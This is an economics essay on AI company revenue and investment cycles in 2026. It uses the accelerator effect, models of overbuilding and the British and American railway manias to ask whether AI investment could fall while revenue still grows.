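### How rivals and customers take part of the gain

A better model earns its maker more only while customers cannot get the same thing elsewhere for less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's long commitments to its suppliers with customers who can leave at any time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than $1.6 billion each on average, so losing one would visibly reduce revenue.

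The results for 2026 suggest that customers did move between labs. OpenAI grew slowly while Claude Code was winning business users, and Anthropic slowed and OpenAI recovered in the quarter when Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had the better models. Google's Neon model was taking market share by December, according to Forlini. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by roughly three-quarters in the second quarter and by almost half in the third, so it was steadier than either company's alone. It makes little difference to the industry when revenue shifts from one lab to another. But each lab must pay for its own contracts, and one that loses revenue cannot use a competitor's to train its next model.

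Customers also keep part of the gain through lower prices. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and would have grown by about $6 billion without price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That estimate assumes that customers would have used the models just as much at the old prices. They would probably have used them less, so the lower prices probably reduced revenue by less than $600 million.

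More efficient models can also lower customers' bills. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 costs customers 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, so a customer would have to give it two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue from that customer to stay level. Some customers will gladly do that, but others already find their bills too high. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that one consultant's client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and that an early investor in Anthropic described companies as starting to notice their costs.

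Buyers who do not want to pay those bills can use a cheaper model that is nearly as good. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives the example of Qwen 3.5-35B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, against $3.00 for Sonnet 4.5. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 each year. Tests somewhat overstate the value of cheap models, since buyers also care about reliability on long tasks. Even so, when prices fall that fast, a lab has little time to charge a premium for any one improvement, and buyers who do not need the newest capability can wait for the price to drop.

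### Two ways to count the same sale

OpenAI's run rate appeared to fall from $70 billion to $50 billion between September and October 2026, although it had not lost any sales. The apparent drop came from how companies count sales through partners, mainly the big cloud providers that resell AI models to their own customers.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, illustrates the difference in accounting with a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods are legitimate, and the choice depends on factors such as which company controls the relationship with the customer. The $70 billion figure was OpenAI's attempt to show investors what its revenue would be under Anthropic's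 method.

The method changes the apparent size and margins of a company but not its profit. If the cloud provider keeps $20 of the $100 and the AI company's other costs are $70, the profit is $10 either way. That is 10 percent of revenue under Anthropic's method and 12.5 percent under OpenAI's. Strauss and O'Reilly note that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company does not disclose how much it pays them.

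This accounting difference makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, about level with the $70 billion that OpenAI would have reported by the same method in September. The $105 billion total for August probably also mixes the two methods, adding Anthropic's $65 billion, which includes the cloud providers' cut, to a little over $40 billion for OpenAI, which excludes it. Using one method for both companies would change the total, but it would not change the growth rate much unless the share of sales through partners had shifted.

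One weakness of run rates is that companies choose which period to scale up to a year, and it can be a quarter, a month or even a day. According to Landymore, OpenAI takes the income from active subscriptions in a recent period and adds a projection of a year's usage. Its customers do not promise to keep up that usage. The projection holds up fairly well for the third quarter, when revenue of about $10 billion was consistent with August's run rate of $40 billion.

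### Whether each model pays for itself

AI companies whose revenue does not cover their costs can argue that each model still earns more than it cost to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* discusses it. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also trains a model for $1 billion, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on the next one.

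| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model returns twice what it cost to train, but the company's loss grows every year because, while one model is earning income, the company spends ten times that model's training cost on the next one. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* quotes Amodei's summary: "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." On this view, the losses are an investment that the company could stop making. If the $10 billion model brings in $20 billion in 2026 and the company spends only another $10 billion on training that year, it makes a $10 billion profit.

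The argument depends on the cost of running the models, which the table leaves out. If running a model uses up half of its revenue, a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million only breaks even. Estimates of the margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, vary widely. A reader commenting on the forum post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* calculated that a very large model would have to be priced at about $2 per million input tokens to have a 50 percent margin. Anthropic charged $5 for Opus 4.7, and the research firm SemiAnalysis put its margin above 70 percent. OpenAI's adjusted margin fell from 40 to 33 percent in 2025, as the cost of running its models quadrupled to $8.4 billion. OpenAI serves a huge number of free users, which probably explains part of the gap.

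The time a model has to earn its money back matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimated the finances of the "GPT-5 bundle", the products OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its leading model in late 2025. Revenue comfortably exceeded the cost of running the models, but marketing and staff expenses used up nearly all of the difference. Even before those expenses, OpenAI's profit over GPT-5's four months as its leading model was only about $3 billion, less than it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch.

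OpenAI had little time to earn back the cost of GPT-5 by continuing to sell it. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), a repost of the same analysis, says that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months, and concludes that a leading model is best understood as infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. The estimate may be too harsh on GPT-5, since some of the research in those four months must have helped later models too. Even so, GPT-5 is the only model with a detailed estimate, and it does not fit Amodei's pattern.

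His option to stop training new models is doubtful for the same reason. A company that did so would keep its customers only until a rival offered something better or an open model offered the same for less. The $10 billion profit in the example depends on an unimproved product still bringing in $20 billion while competitors continue to spend. Every company could stop at once if larger models no longer brought better results, but their products would become more alike, and competition would push prices down.

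Anthropic has lost less relative to its revenue than the company in Amodei's example, whose 2025 loss in the table is four times revenue. Anthropic's operating loss was less than twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, and $1.3 billion, about 4 percent of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. This was partly due to lucky timing. The company buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in early 2026 reflected an earlier guess about demand. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144 percent and compute costs only 64 percent, which produced its first operating profit.

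Anthropic's compute costs rose 77 percent in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 47 percent. To serve its customers, it had to buy $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' gifts to charity in shares, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI is much further from making a profit. According to Landymore, its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, more than its revenue for the period.

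### How small and how continuous the gains were

The two big increases in AI revenue came with large improvements, the first chatbot that the general public wanted to use and the first coding agents that programmers could rely on for real work. Between them, revenue grew largely because more people started using existing AI products. The small updates of 2026 had mixed results. Revenue grew more slowly after Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and didn't grow after GPT-6.2. These updates may still have been necessary, because a company that released nothing would probably have lost customers to its rivals. If so, small improvements mainly protect existing revenue and provide little new money for the next improvement.

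AI revenue growth can fairly be called continuous for the industry over whole years, but not for a single company over a few months. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has at least tripled every year since 2023. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July 2026. If that was July's revenue times twelve, the company's revenue was about $5.4 billion in July and averaged $5.8 billion in August and September. Most of the third quarter's growth had therefore happened by July, and average monthly revenue over the next two months was only about 7 percent higher. This calculation is rough because Anthropic may define its run rate differently, but it fits a business that grows in bursts.

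Bursts of growth are a problem for a company that must decide its spending long in advance. Anthropic's growth fell by two-thirds from one quarter to the next, but it signs contracts for compute four to six quarters ahead.

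## Why investment can fall while revenue still grows

A fast-growing business spends most of its equipment budget on growth. When growth slows, it needs to buy less equipment, even if its sales keep rising. Investment therefore depends on how fast demand grows, which economists call the accelerator effect. A company that orders capacity a year or more ahead can run into trouble long before its sales fall.

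### The accelerator effect

Several economists worked out the idea early in the twentieth century, including Clark in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (1917). It later became central to Keynesian theories of the business cycle, according to HET Website's *The Aftalion-Clark Accelerator*.

Mises Daily's *The Accelerator and Say's Law* (1956) gives a typical example. A factory needs 1,000 machines to make the 500,000 units it sells each year. Each machine lasts ten years, so the factory orders 100 replacements a year. Demand then rises by 10 percent. The factory now needs 1,100 machines, so it orders 200 that year, 100 as replacements and 100 extra. The next year demand stays at its new level, and orders drop back to 100. The machine maker's sales have doubled and then halved, although the factory's sales never fell.

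The general formula needs two numbers. One is v, the capital an industry needs for each dollar of yearly revenue, so that revenue of R requires capital of vR. The other is d, the share of capital that wears out each year. At the start of a year the industry still has (1 − d) of last year's capital, and investment makes up the difference:

I(t) = vR(t) − (1 − d)vR(t−1)

The table takes v = 2 and d = 0.2.

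| Year | Revenue | Capital needed | Capital left from the year before | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | | |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| 4 | 440 | 880 | 640 | 240 |

In year 4, revenue grows by 10 percent but investment halves, which meets Grunewald's 50 percent test for an AI winter. This happens even though nobody in the example has made a mistake, all the equipment is in use and the customers are paying. If revenue kept growing at 10 percent a year, investment would too, and would not return to its year 3 level until year 12.

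If g is the growth rate of revenue, the formula becomes I(t) = vR(t−1)(g + d). The percentage fall in investment does not depend on v, because v multiplies investment equally in every year. HET Website assumes that v is below 1, but investment in the example would still halve. The fall depends on d and on how growth changes from one year to the next. With d at 0.2, an industry whose revenue has just doubled must grow by another 40 percent to keep investment level. If revenue has just tripled, as the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has, it must grow by another 53 percent, and growth below about 17 percent would cut investment by more than half. The economist Paul Samuelson, quoted in Mises Daily, compared the economy to people who have to keep running to stand still, and thought it might have to run faster and faster.

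The formula fits the compute that serves customers better than the compute that trains new models. Labs buy training compute in the hope of earning revenue later, so depending on what investors believe, spending on it could hold up when sales slow or collapse while sales are still growing fast.

### Objections to the accelerator

The 1956 article described the factory in order to attack the theory. It argued that few firms use their equipment to the full, and cited a New York newspaper that ran its presses only 11 percent of the time. Such a firm can meet new demand without buying more equipment. Managers also plan for the demand they expect, rather than responding mechanically to last year's sales. Better technology changes how much equipment a given output requires. The article accepted that equipment makers have larger swings than their customers, but denied that the accelerator was the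 cause.

Spare capacity delays purchases at the start of a boom, but it gives less protection to a company that is already short of equipment, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026.

Changes in technology can make the fall larger or smaller. If better chips cut v from 2 to 1.8 in year 4, the industry needs capital of 792, and investment falls by 68 percent instead of 50. If new products need more computing for each dollar of sales and v rises to 2.4, investment falls by 13 percent. An AI industry that kept finding uses for more compute per customer could avoid most of the fall, as long as customers paid enough to cover the cost.

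A manager who knew that growth would slow in year 4 would still need capital of 800 in year 3 to serve that year's customers, and could avoid the later drop in investment only by turning some of them away. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that AI firms are reluctant to do this because too little capacity makes service slow or unreliable, which drives users to competitors. Too much capacity damages returns and may set off a market correction. A firm unsure which error it is about to make has some reason to prefer building too much, since lost customers may not come back.

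### Why industries build too much

Overbuilding, or installing more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost, makes investment fall further. It happens most easily when construction is slow, because builders must then guess at future demand. In the table below, the builders from the earlier example see revenue double twice and, in year 4, order enough capital for revenue to double again, to 800. Revenue reaches only 440 and then grows by 10 percent a year.

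| Year | Revenue | Investment if builders guess right | Investment if they expect another doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 480 | 480 |
| 4 | 440 | 240 | 960 |
| 5 | 484 | 264 | 0 |
| 6 | 532 | 290 | 41 |
| 7 | 586 | 319 | 319 |

The mistake delays the fall in investment by a year and makes it nearly total. Investment doubles in year 4, so the industry looks healthiest just when it has gone wrong. Its suppliers then sell almost nothing for two years, even though revenue has grown every year.

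Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson's study of ship prices traced such waves to two errors. Shipowners expect high prices to last longer than they do, and they overlook that their competitors, seeing the same prices, are ordering ships too. A master's thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, tested for both errors in another part of the industry. Investors did value ships as if earnings would return to normal much more slowly than they did. But the level of investment did not significantly predict poor returns, so the thesis rejected the idea that owners neglect their competitors. One insignificant result doesn't refute that idea, but the evidence for over-optimism about prices is stronger.

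Firms may also overbuild without misjudging anything. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions. Each firm gains by spending more than its competitors, but part of its gain comes at their expense, so total spending exceeds what the technology is worth to society. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that spending is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times that level if demand responds less to price. In the model, a bigger boom leads to a deeper bust, and the rush to commit money early makes a bust more likely.

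These figures depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. Customers moved quickly between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, which suggests that a lead may not last. If so, winning is worth less than the model implies, and companies spending heavily to win are simply overinvesting.

*Progress and peril*, a chapter of the BIS's annual report for 2026, warns that firms facing scarce electricity and chips may sign long contracts to secure future supply. They must then honor those contracts after the shortage ends, even if demand disappoints.

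### Debt and nervous lenders

When builders have borrowed to expand, disappointing growth leaves them short of cash. Suppose the over-optimistic builders borrowed for their year 4 expansion and owe 200 a year. They expected revenue of 800, so the payments would have taken a quarter of it. Their revenue is actually 440, so the payments take 45 percent, and the builders still have to pay for electricity and staff. Although their revenue has risen, they need to cut spending, and next year's construction is the easiest thing to cut.

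Lenders tend to withdraw together, since they read the same news and each fears being the last to leave. A company that planned to repay old loans with new ones may then fail, even though it could eventually have repaid everyone. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railroads had more bonds to sell than investors wanted, many went bankrupt, and the panic of 1873 followed. Failing companies sell their equipment, and if it is specialized, the most likely buyers are competitors with the same problem. Prices collapse, the collateral behind other companies' loans loses value, and lenders become even more cautious. In *The AI investment race*, the losses from such fire sales grow with the amount of debt.

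The damage also reaches firms that never bet on AI demand. BIS singles out the contractors that design and build data centers, which have comparatively weak finances and would struggle to service their debts if the technology giants cut back.

Lenders may pull out even when customers are happy with the technology. EconoFact distinguishes a bust of "dashed expectations", in which the technology disappoints, from a profitability bust, in which it works but investors cannot capture enough of the gains to recover their investment. Competition passes the gains on to users instead. Overbuilding makes a profitability bust more likely, because owners of idle equipment will accept almost any price that covers the cost of running it.

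### A model of boom and bust among related technologies

*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which booms and busts arise without an outside shock. The model gives each technology four variables: supply x, demand y, investment z and market capacity u, the largest demand the market can hold. A dash, as in x′, marks the rate of change over time.

- Supply: x′ = bz − δx. Investment adds to supply, and existing supply decays.
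- Demand: y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy. Demand grows until it nears market capacity, and sales use it up, as a meal uses up hunger.
- Investment: z′ = αxy − cz. Sales bring in investment, which fades without them.
- Market capacity: u′ = σ × (demand for related technologies beyond the technology's own), or zero if there is none. Capacity never shrinks.

The term αxy stands for sales. Investment rises in proportion to sales, so the model includes the loop that the steady-revenue claim depends on.

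In a single market with a fixed capacity, the outcome depends on α, the strength of the link between supply, demand and investment. When α is below 0.001, sales are too weak to sustain investment and supply dies out. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles at a steady level. Above that, it cycles forever because strong sales attract so much investment that supply overshoots. The new supply exhausts demand, investment stops, and demand recovers until the cycle starts again.

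Roman and Bertolotti then linked each of ten technologies to five others, so that growth in one enlarges the market for its neighbors. They call the strength of this link, σ, the diffusion rate, though it measures spillover between technologies, not the spread of a product to more users. With α at 0.001, a σ of 0.001 gave an initial overshoot and then a steady state. A σ of 0.005 gave irregular booms and busts, and two runs that began almost identically soon diverged. Each boom was generally larger than the one before, until demand collapsed to zero. The busts happened even though market capacity was huge and kept growing. When a few technologies had most of the links, the system became unstable at lower values of α and σ.

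The researchers did not fit the model to data on AI. They chose parameters to illustrate typical behavior and compared the results by eye with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that people trade online. Because the model can produce either steady growth or chaos, it is of little use for forecasting until someone measures which of the two applies to AI. It also leaves out prices, profits and debts. A single parameter, α, governs both how fast customers buy and how strongly investors respond, so the model cannot separate the two effects. In a bust, demand falls along with investment, so the model does not show investment falling while revenue grows.

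They also advise policymakers to slow investment and increase diffusion, which fits awkwardly with the results because more diffusion is one cause of the chaos in the full model. The model does establish the narrower but useful point that real sales alone do not make a loop from sales to investment stable. They conclude that a new winter is plausible but not inevitable.

### Perez's account of technological revolutions

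In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology and economic change, argued that busts are a normal stage in the spread of major technologies. She identified five technological revolutions, beginning with the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Roehner's (2003) review of the book describes her four phases. In irruption, financial capital pours into a new technology. In frenzy, investment no longer reflects what the technology can do. In synergy, selection separates the useful applications from the rest, and in maturity, progress levels off.

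Perez places a crash between frenzy and synergy, with prosperity afterward. She published during the slump after the dot-com crash, when many people had given up on the internet, and argued that the slump was a natural transition to a "new Golden Age", in the words of the technology newsletter Stratechery. She expects investment to collapse midway even when the technology succeeds, which contradicts the strong version of the steady-revenue claim. Her account is compatible with the weak version because the collapse ends.

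Roehner admired the book but pointed out that it rests on five cases. Five cases cannot test an explanation with more than five adjustable parts. He suggested adding smaller revolutions, such as nylon and jetliners. Most of the book's tables were also qualitative, and Perez herself called her results tentative.

Such a list also suffers from hindsight. It includes only technologies that changed the world, so it leaves out any that attracted a frenzy and then came to nothing. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diets of champion racehorses. Even if all the winners ate oats, the losers may have eaten them too. They instead studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, chosen whether or not a bubble had followed. They found that four things make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about who will profit, companies whose fortunes depend almost wholly on the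 innovation, a persuasive story about its future, and an influx of inexperienced investors. Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 let the public invest in a company that depends almost wholly on AI.

Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues also used a larger sample in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), testing share prices after 51 innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. Bubbles may even help the innovating companies by letting them raise money on better terms, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). Both samples are much better than Perez's for judging how often bubbles occur, but they cover share prices and don't measure how far construction falls afterward.

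It is also unclear where AI belongs in Perez's sequence. If AI is a late stage of the computer revolution, that revolution's frenzy ended with the dot-com crash, but if AI is a sixth revolution, its frenzy may be happening now. Scholars even disagree about the list of past revolutions, which Perez and Murray Leach (2022) survey in *Technological Revolutions*.

The economist Ricardo Caballero reaches a related conclusion without relying on historical cases. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), overvalued shares encourage investment in AI capital, which shifts income toward its owners, who save much of it. Over time their savings lower interest rates, and the economy can settle at a permanently higher level of capital than it would have reached without the overvaluation, even after the overvaluation ends. Staying at that level requires replacing the capital as it wears out, which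 matters a great deal if it is mostly computer chips.

### What would protect an industry

The most natural protection against a fall in investment is demand that exceeds supply. In the first example, the industry always installed the capital it needed at once. HET Website also gives a version in which firms close only part of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they need each year, because factories cannot deliver faster. If firms close half the gap, investment in years 2 to 4 is 140, 310 and 275, so it falls by 11 percent instead of 50. At the end of year 4 the industry has capital of 715 but could use 880, so it still has a backlog. But a backlog protects investment only if the demand behind it is real, and customers who order early because they fear a shortage can cancel once it eases.

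Short-lived assets help sustain investment because owners must keep replacing them. The next table repeats the first example, with v at 2 and revenue rising from 400 to 440, for equipment that wears out at different speeds.

| Share wearing out each year | Investment in year 3 | Investment in year 4 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 420 | 120 | 71 percent |
| 20 percent | 480 | 240 | 50 percent |
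| 50 percent | 600 | 480 | 20 percent |

A glut also clears faster when equipment wears out quickly. If half of the overbuilt capital wore out in a year, the industry would be buying again in year 5. More than half of AI capital spending goes on servers and chips that last only a few years, according to The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*. AI should therefore suffer less from the pure accelerator effect than an industry that builds track or tunnels.

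The protection is expensive, because at 50 percent wear the industry in the table must spend 400 of its 440 in revenue in year 4 just to replace what it has lost. An owner who is short of cash can also postpone replacement, since a chip that newer chips have made uneconomic usually still runs.

Paying for investment from current profits removes the danger that lenders will leave, but few fast-growing industries with heavy equipment can do it. In the first example, investment in years 2 and 3 equals 120 percent of revenue. An industry that kept half of its revenue after running costs could pay for growth of only about 7 percent a year by itself. If v were one instead of two, so that each dollar of revenue needed one dollar of capital, it could pay for growth of 60 percent. Growth above these rates requires outside money or profits from another line of business.

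The largest cloud companies can pay for AI with profits from older products that have little to do with it. But BIS reported in June 2026 that their spending commitments were outpacing their earnings, and that some were borrowing to cover the difference. Shareholders can also object to the spending, and a recession that reduced advertising or software sales would shrink those profits even if AI products kept their customers.

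## Railways: rising traffic and collapsing investment

Britain's railways in the 1840s are the clearest historical case of investment collapsing while revenue kept rising. The technology worked and customers badly wanted it, since carting coal a dozen miles by road could double its price. At the peak, in 1847, investors put about 7 percent of national income into railway construction. By 1852 that spending had fallen 78 percent, although the companies' revenue had risen every year.

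### How a railway raised its money

A railway needed land, and only Parliament could force landowners to sell it. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how promoters obtained this power. They advertised for subscribers, usually in newspapers, and had to submit their plans by the end of November for Parliament to consider the next year. They also had to submit a contract in which subscribers who had already paid a 10 percent deposit promised to provide three-quarters of the company's capital. Each subscriber received scrip, a certificate that entitled the holder to shares if Parliament approved the line.

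Investors paid a deposit on each share, and the railway company collected the rest in installments, known as calls, as construction required it. In a satirical story from 1845, buyers put down £1 on a £20 share and still owed £19, terms that Odlyzko (2012) considers typical in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. The original subscriber remained liable for the calls even after selling the scrip. Work usually began about a year after approval and took several more years, so spending in any one year depended largely on promises that investors had made earlier.

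Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The country had only about 2,000 miles in service when the boom began.

### Spending fell while revenue rose

The figures for spending, mileage and revenue below come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. The share prices, which end in 1850, come from Campbell (2012), *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*. They are year-end prices for established companies that paid dividends, as a percentage of par, the amount shareholders had paid in. Money is in millions of pounds, except revenue per mile, which is in pounds.

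| Year | Capital spending | Share of GDP | Miles open | Passenger revenue | Freight revenue | Total revenue | Revenue per mile | Share price (% of par) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2,202 | 125 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2,328 | 150 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 2,499 | 160 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 2,470 | 136 |
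| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 2,129 | 112 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 1,833 | 88 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 1,890 | 70 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 1,918 | 77 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 1.8% | 6,890 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 2,090 | |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 2,045 | |

Share prices peaked in August 1845, at 180 percent of par, and dropped sharply that autumn. Spending more than tripled over the next two years, because companies were still building the lines that Parliament had approved and shareholders still owed instalments on their shares. By 1850 few shareholders wanted the work to continue, but companies thought it better to finish a line and earn a small return than to abandon it and earn nothing.

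Spending fell by a quarter in 1848, by another quarter in 1849 and by almost half in 1850. It then stayed between £9 million and £13 million a year for the rest of the decade. The decline easily meets Grunewald's test of a 50 percent drawdown. Total revenue did not fall until 1858, and then by only 1 percent.

A poor economy explains little of the decline. Odlyzko finds that Britain's financial panic of 1847 barely affected railway investment. The steepest fall came in 1850, a year of general prosperity. The accelerator effect explains only part of the decline, because revenue grew about as fast in 1850 (11 percent) as in 1847 (12 percent). The larger cause was overbuilding. The industry had about £15 of capital for each pound of yearly revenue in 1843 and nearly £21 in 1849.

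Dividends were also a late warning to investors. Established companies paid 4.4 percent of par at the start of 1843 and 7.3 percent in July 1847, almost two years after their shares had peaked. By the end of 1850 they were paying 2.9 percent.

### Why the new lines earned so little

Between 1845 and 1848, total railway revenue rose by 61 percent, but revenue per mile fell by 27 percent. The early companies had taken the best routes, so later ones had to build in less populated areas or alongside existing railways. Campbell and Turner (2015) measured both effects in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, using old timetables and census returns.

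They found that the typical district with a station in 1843 had about 27,700 people. The typical district that gained its first station between 1843 and 1850 had about 20,700, spread more thinly. To measure competition, they deleted each stretch of line from the network in turn and checked whether a passenger could still complete the journey by rail. In 1843, 67 percent of stretches had no alternative route, but by 1850 this was true of only 18 percent of the same stretches.

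Competition helped push fares down. The average third-class fare on established lines fell from 1.2 to 0.9 pence a mile between 1843 and 1850. Passenger numbers rose from 24 million in 1842 to 67 million in 1850, but the average passenger paid nearly a quarter less per trip, partly because more people traveled in the cheaper classes.

The new lines earned the least. In 1850 established companies earned an average of 3.3 percent on their capital, down from 4.7 percent in 1843, while new companies earned 1.9 percent. The average for new companies is rough because only six supplied usable accounts, but Campbell cites an inquiry that found the same pattern within one company, the York and North Midland Railway. Its lines from before the boom returned 7 percent, those approved in 1845 returned 0.6 percent, and those approved in 1846 returned less than 0.1 percent.

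### How the forecasts went wrong

Railway promoters hired specialists known as traffic takers, who estimated a line's future revenue from the traffic already using the roads and canals along its route. This method had worked very well in the 1830s, when companies were connecting the main cities. But it ignored competition between railways, so two companies planning lines between the same towns could both count the same customers.

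Odlyzko traces shareholders' losses to three errors. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, running costs took about half of revenue instead of the expected 40 percent, and revenue was 30 to 40 percent below forecast. Promoters had officially forecast a profit of only about 7 percent of capital, so there was little room for error.

Suppose a line was expected to cost £100 to build and earn £7 a year after running costs. With running costs at 40 percent of revenue, it needed £11.67 in revenue. If revenue fell 35 percent short, to £7.58, and running costs took half of it, £3.79 was left. If the line had also cost £150 to build, it returned 2.5 percent. This is close to what the industry paid in 1850, and less than the 3 percent investors could earn on safe government debt.

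Investors had hoped for more than the official forecasts. A few early lines paid about 10 percent, and many people expected the new ones to do the same. Odlyzko calculates that meeting these hopes would have required railway revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, more than a tenth of the whole economy. Revenue was £6 million in 1845, so reaching £60 million in six years would have required growth of about 47 percent a year. Revenue actually grew 14 percent a year, to £15 million in 1852.

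Recent experience made the hope seem reasonable. Railway shares had also crashed in 1837, after a smaller boom, and spending had fallen 56 percent between 1839 and 1843. But the lines from that boom turned out profitable, as Odlyzko (2010) points out in *This time is different*, so people who had warned about railways in the 1830s looked foolish by 1845. Most skeptics of the second boom worried whether the country could find the money and labor to build the lines, and hardly any asked whether enough people would use them.

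Campbell is less critical of the investors. He compared railway shares with those of 22 large companies in other industries every week for eight years. Investors predicted dividend changes well for about two years ahead and badly after that. When he allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, railway shares were not overpriced in any of the 417 weeks. When he allowed for six years of growth, they were overpriced in 41 weeks, all between 1844 and 1846.

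Odlyzko thinks investors could have used ordinary arithmetic to foresee the trouble. They ignored a widely read survey by the science writer Dionysius Lardner that set out the main argument in October 1846. The two findings are compatible, because investors can price the next two years correctly without asking how large the market will be in ten years. Rising income was good evidence about the near future, but it was a poor guide to the return on lines that would take years to build.

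### Why established companies kept building

The established railways had the most to lose from new lines, yet they built much of the new network themselves. In 1843 the London and South Western had a monopoly on the 80-mile journey from London to Southampton. By 1850 a passenger could take a route only eight miles longer, travelling most of the way with the rival Great Western and finishing on the London and South Western. A company that refused to expand would have left such routes to its rivals.

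Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. They estimated that if the established companies had merged but built nothing, and other firms had laid the same track, an average of 55 percent of an established company's routes would have been free of outside competition in 1850, compared with the actual 66 percent. They also found that larger networks earned higher returns, though profit figures were available for only 17 companies, and some of the largest may have done better because they owned the best old routes.

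McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, blames the managers. He argues that the established companies began the expansion in 1843 and 1844, before the rush of new promoters. The companies paid for it by offering new shares to existing shareholders, who made high returns on the offers while share prices were rising. This helps explain why shareholders supported the expansion and why outsiders wanted to copy it. If he is right, the established companies helped create the threat that, according to Campbell and Turner, they were responding to. Campbell and Turner agree with him that the new lines were bad for shareholders, and neither account suggests that demand for rail travel had weakened.

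Passengers and shippers probably gained more than the shareholders lost. Hardly any British line went bankrupt, and almost all stayed open. Companies had raised most of their money by selling shares, so they could cut dividends without defaulting. Investment also came back, but only after about ten years of low spending. In the 1860s another boom added about as much mileage as the first had (Odlyzko 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*).

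### The American crashes of 1873 and 1893

American railroads relied much more on borrowed money, and their busts brought mass bankruptcies. According to EconoFact, the failures of the early 1870s brought down one of the biggest banks in New York. Construction fell by about three-quarters, from more than 7,000 miles of track in 1872 to fewer than 2,000 in 1875. Railroad revenue fell much less, by roughly a tenth between 1873 and 1877, as a long depression set in and companies cut their rates.

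After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, a form of bankruptcy in which a court appoints someone to run the business. New construction had peaked at around 13,000 miles in 1887 and fell below 2,000 miles a year in the mid-1890s. Freight traffic fell from about 94 billion ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile) in 1893 to 80 billion in 1894, but passed its 1893 level in 1896.

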